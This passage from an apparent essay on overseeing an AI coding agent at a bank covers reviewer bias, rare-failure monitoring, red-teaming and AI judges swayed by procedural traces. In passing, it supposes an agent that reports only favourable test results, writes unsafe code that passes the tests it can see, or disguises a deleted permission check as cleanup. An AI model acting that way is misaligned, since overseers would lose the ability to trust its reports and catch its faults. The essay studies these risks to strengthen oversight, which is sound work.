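If the gaps are 40 and −20 points, the order effect is (40 + 20) / 2, or 30 points, and he is 10 points more lenient. The bank can't do this calculation for a single change, but it can treat any large gap as a reason to investigate.

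Just averaging the two ratings would be a mistake. The average of 35% and 81% is 58%, which may cancel out part of the order effect, but the bank still needs someone to find out whether another check protects refunds.

Averaging also can't remove an error that the reviewers share. Let b be the shared error, s the typical size of each reviewer's individual error, and n the number of reviewers. If the individual errors are independent and average out to zero, then

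expected squared error of the average = b² + s² / n

Suppose the true risk is 15%, seeing the agent's estimate of 2% lowers every reviewer's estimate by 9 points, and each reviewer also has an individual error of about 6 points. The table gives the typical error of the average estimate, which is the square root of this formula.

| Number of reviewers | All saw the agent's 2% | None saw it |
|---|---|---|
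| 1 | 10.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 9.0 points | 0.6 points |

In this example, one reviewer who hasn't seen the number does better than the average of a hundred who have.

Averaging also can't restore evidence that nobody saw. If the report leaves out the permission check and neither reviewer opens that file, they may both approve the change, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If each has an independent 10% chance of opening the file, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If both open only the files that the agent mentions, that chance is zero. The bank should therefore give reviewers different files to start with. It also shouldn't settle questions of fact by vote. If one of five reviewers shows that anybody can issue refunds, that finding should override the other four approvals.

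Independent review takes at least twice as many hours, and there is little evidence about how much it would benefit the bank. Only two of the 100 experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed studied group decisions, and both tested debiasing rather than a different way of organizing the group's work.

### Evidence the agent did not choose

Hiding, delaying and shuffling change only how reviewers see what the agent supplied. If the agent ran ten tests and reported only three passes, reviewers need results that it didn't select. The bank's own software could rerun the old refund tests, run others chosen at random and list every deleted line that mentions permissions, all without AI.

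With the pass rates assumed earlier (50% for a flawed change and 90% for a sound one), three passing results chosen by the agent were almost no evidence. If the bank chooses five tests and the change passes them all, an engineer who was undecided beforehand should be about 95% confident that it is sound. But a sound change would fail at least one of the five 41% of the time, so she would have to investigate failures instead of rejecting the change automatically.

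Somebody has to write and maintain these tests, and they cover only the problems that person thought of. An agent with access to the tests could write unsafe code that passes them, so the bank should withhold some of them from it. The bank should also collect the test results before the engineer reads the report, since the freelancers in Recchia's study grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers even after doing their own research.

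### Monitors and rare failures

Another problem for a monitor who reads hundreds of changes a day is that almost all of them are fine. Psychologists have studied this mainly by having people search for a letter among other letters or for a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

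*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies consistently attribute the effect mainly to a shift in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity.

Some of that shift is reasonable. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a monitor should reject a change when the evidence is at least this many times more likely for a bad change than for a good one:

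required ratio = (share of good changes / share of bad changes) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 1% of changes are bad and both errors do equal harm, the ratio is 99, compared with 1 if half the changes were bad. A monitor who becomes more lenient as failures get rarer may therefore make fewer mistakes in total. But if missing a bad change does 500 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the ratio falls to about 0.2, and she should reject even some changes that look more like good ones than bad ones. The danger is that she adjusts for how rare failures are but not for how much harm they do.

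Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, have had little success. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed, including forced delays, splitting the display into two parts and showing people which areas they hadn't looked at. Recording people on video improved detection in general but did not reduce the effect. Having two people search produced mixed results. Letting people correct a hasty answer reduced misses in one study, but according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, it made only a marginal difference on hard tasks. Rewards may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

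Planting known targets has worked better. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among L shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each. Detection in the ordinary displays improved, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The results were similar when the extra displays came in one block, half of them with a T. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that improved detection, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

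Airports already use such a system, called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In the earlier example of 2,000 changes, 20 of them bad, the bank would have to plant about 200 bad changes to raise their share from 1% to 10%, which would add a tenth to the reviewers' work.

The planted failures would also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker's participants searched for both T's and O's, the benefit was greatest for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more toward shapes like that letter, but did not inspect more shapes overall. Practice on particular diseases gave the Brazilian doctors a similarly narrow benefit.

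Feedback on ordinary work can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which experts and novices looked for rare abnormal blood cells. Both groups became more reluctant to report one when they received feedback after each answer, but not when they received none. People seem to learn from the feedback how rare the targets are. If the bank tells the engineer how every routine change turned out, she will mostly learn that changes are safe. But giving her no feedback is also risky, because in some classification tasks without feedback, people start to count milder cases as targets when real ones become rare.

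Another approach is to train people on harmless items. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe objects and then searched simulated baggage. The training improved their sensitivity. This approach is attractive for monitors because nobody can list every way an AI might fail. The engineer could learn to recognise routine renaming, formatting and cleanup, and spend her time on the rest. But an agent could exploit this habit by describing a deleted check as cleanup.

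Planted cases also lose value if people recognise them. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners in Houston knew their workload could include mock cases and sometimes spotted them, which changed their results. Staff may object to such tests too. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* describes a survey of 403 forensic examiners from 21 countries in which fewer than half supported blind testing, and most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower.

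Planting cases may not be the best use of the money, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. All this evidence comes from images that people can inspect quickly, so the same numbers may not apply to reading 900 lines of code.

### Red-teamers choose where to look

A red-teamer can try to cause a rare failure instead of waiting for one. But she has to decide where to look, and her early results can bias that decision. If her first successful attack is a refund request written in French, she may spend the afternoon testing other languages and never try a request from an account without permission.

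An overseer may also anchor on the agent's account of itself. Suppose she asks how it protects refunds, and it describes a permission check. She then designs ten clever ways around the check, when a plain refund request would have shown her that the check no longer exists.

| | Monitor | Red-teamer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | A stream that she doesn't control | Her own tests and questions |
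| Main risk | Missing a rare failure among many good outputs | Searching too long in one area |
| Likely source of bias | The low failure rate and the agent's reports | Her early findings and the model's description of itself |
| Promising safeguard | Varied planted failures and independent checks | A list of attacks written in advance and randomly chosen starting points |
| Remaining gap | Failures unlike the planted ones | Attacks that nobody thought of |

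The doctors, auditors and students in the debiasing trials judged material they were given. No red-teamers took part, so advice for red-teamers rests on analogy. For them, the equivalent of judging first would be to list attacks before reading the documentation or talking to the agent. Software could then pick the next kind of attack at random, and two red-teamers could start at opposite ends of the list and share results only after both had reported.

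These rules have a drawback, because following up promising leads is a large part of a red-teamer's skill. The bank might reserve a third of her time for randomly chosen attacks and let her spend the rest as she likes.

The random part also lets the bank calculate an upper limit on how often such requests would break the system. If 300 randomly drawn requests all fail, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would succeed. It can't calculate that limit from 300 attacks she chose herself, since they may all have tested the same defence. The limit applies only to the kinds of request on the list, and a determined attacker may need only one that isn't on it.

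### AI reviewers have biases too

The bank could have a second AI review every change. It wouldn't become less careful after a long run of good changes, and it might open files the engineer has no time for. But researchers have found that AI judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, their own writing and opinions somebody has already expressed.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how an AI reviewer responds to a procedural trace, a written account of the steps that another AI claims to have taken. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the reviewer could always see the customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the trace. The most elaborate trace included a claim to have verified the requirement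 that a flawed recommendation broke.

| Trace | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed steps and a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

These results are for versions in which the customer reviews had no restaurant names attached. The traces made the AI reviewers much more willing to reject good recommendations but didn't lead them to accept bad ones. The reviewers' sensitivity stayed about the same.

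The reason given for about 60% of the mistaken rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant names eliminated this problem and cut the rejections sharply, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew more detailed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were much less affected. The worst performer, a Qwen model, was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected correct work as when it rightly accepted it, so its confidence couldn't be used to flag mistaken rejections.

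The experiment can't show whether a detailed trace would hide a problem that takes some searching to find, which is the more worrying case for the bank. Chen and colleagues also didn't test people on the same tasks, so the engineer might respond quite differently to a long trace.

Several of the safeguards for people also suit AI reviewers, and some are easier to apply. The bank can remove the agent's explanation before the AI reviewer sees the code. It can also run the same reviewer twice, starting fresh each time, with the evidence in opposite orders. It can't do this with the engineer because she remembers her first reading. A reviewer from a different developer might be less inclined to favour the agent's style, though it could still share some of the agent's blind spots.

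An AI reviewer doesn't remove the need for a human one. Its approval could discourage the engineer from checking for herself, as with the traffic light in the trial on physicians. It could also reject too many good changes. At the rates in the table, an AI reviewer given detailed traces would catch all 20 bad changes out of 2,000 but would also reject 1,188 good ones. If the engineer had to check every rejection, only about one in 60 would be a bad change, so she would again be looking for rare failures among work that is nearly all fine.
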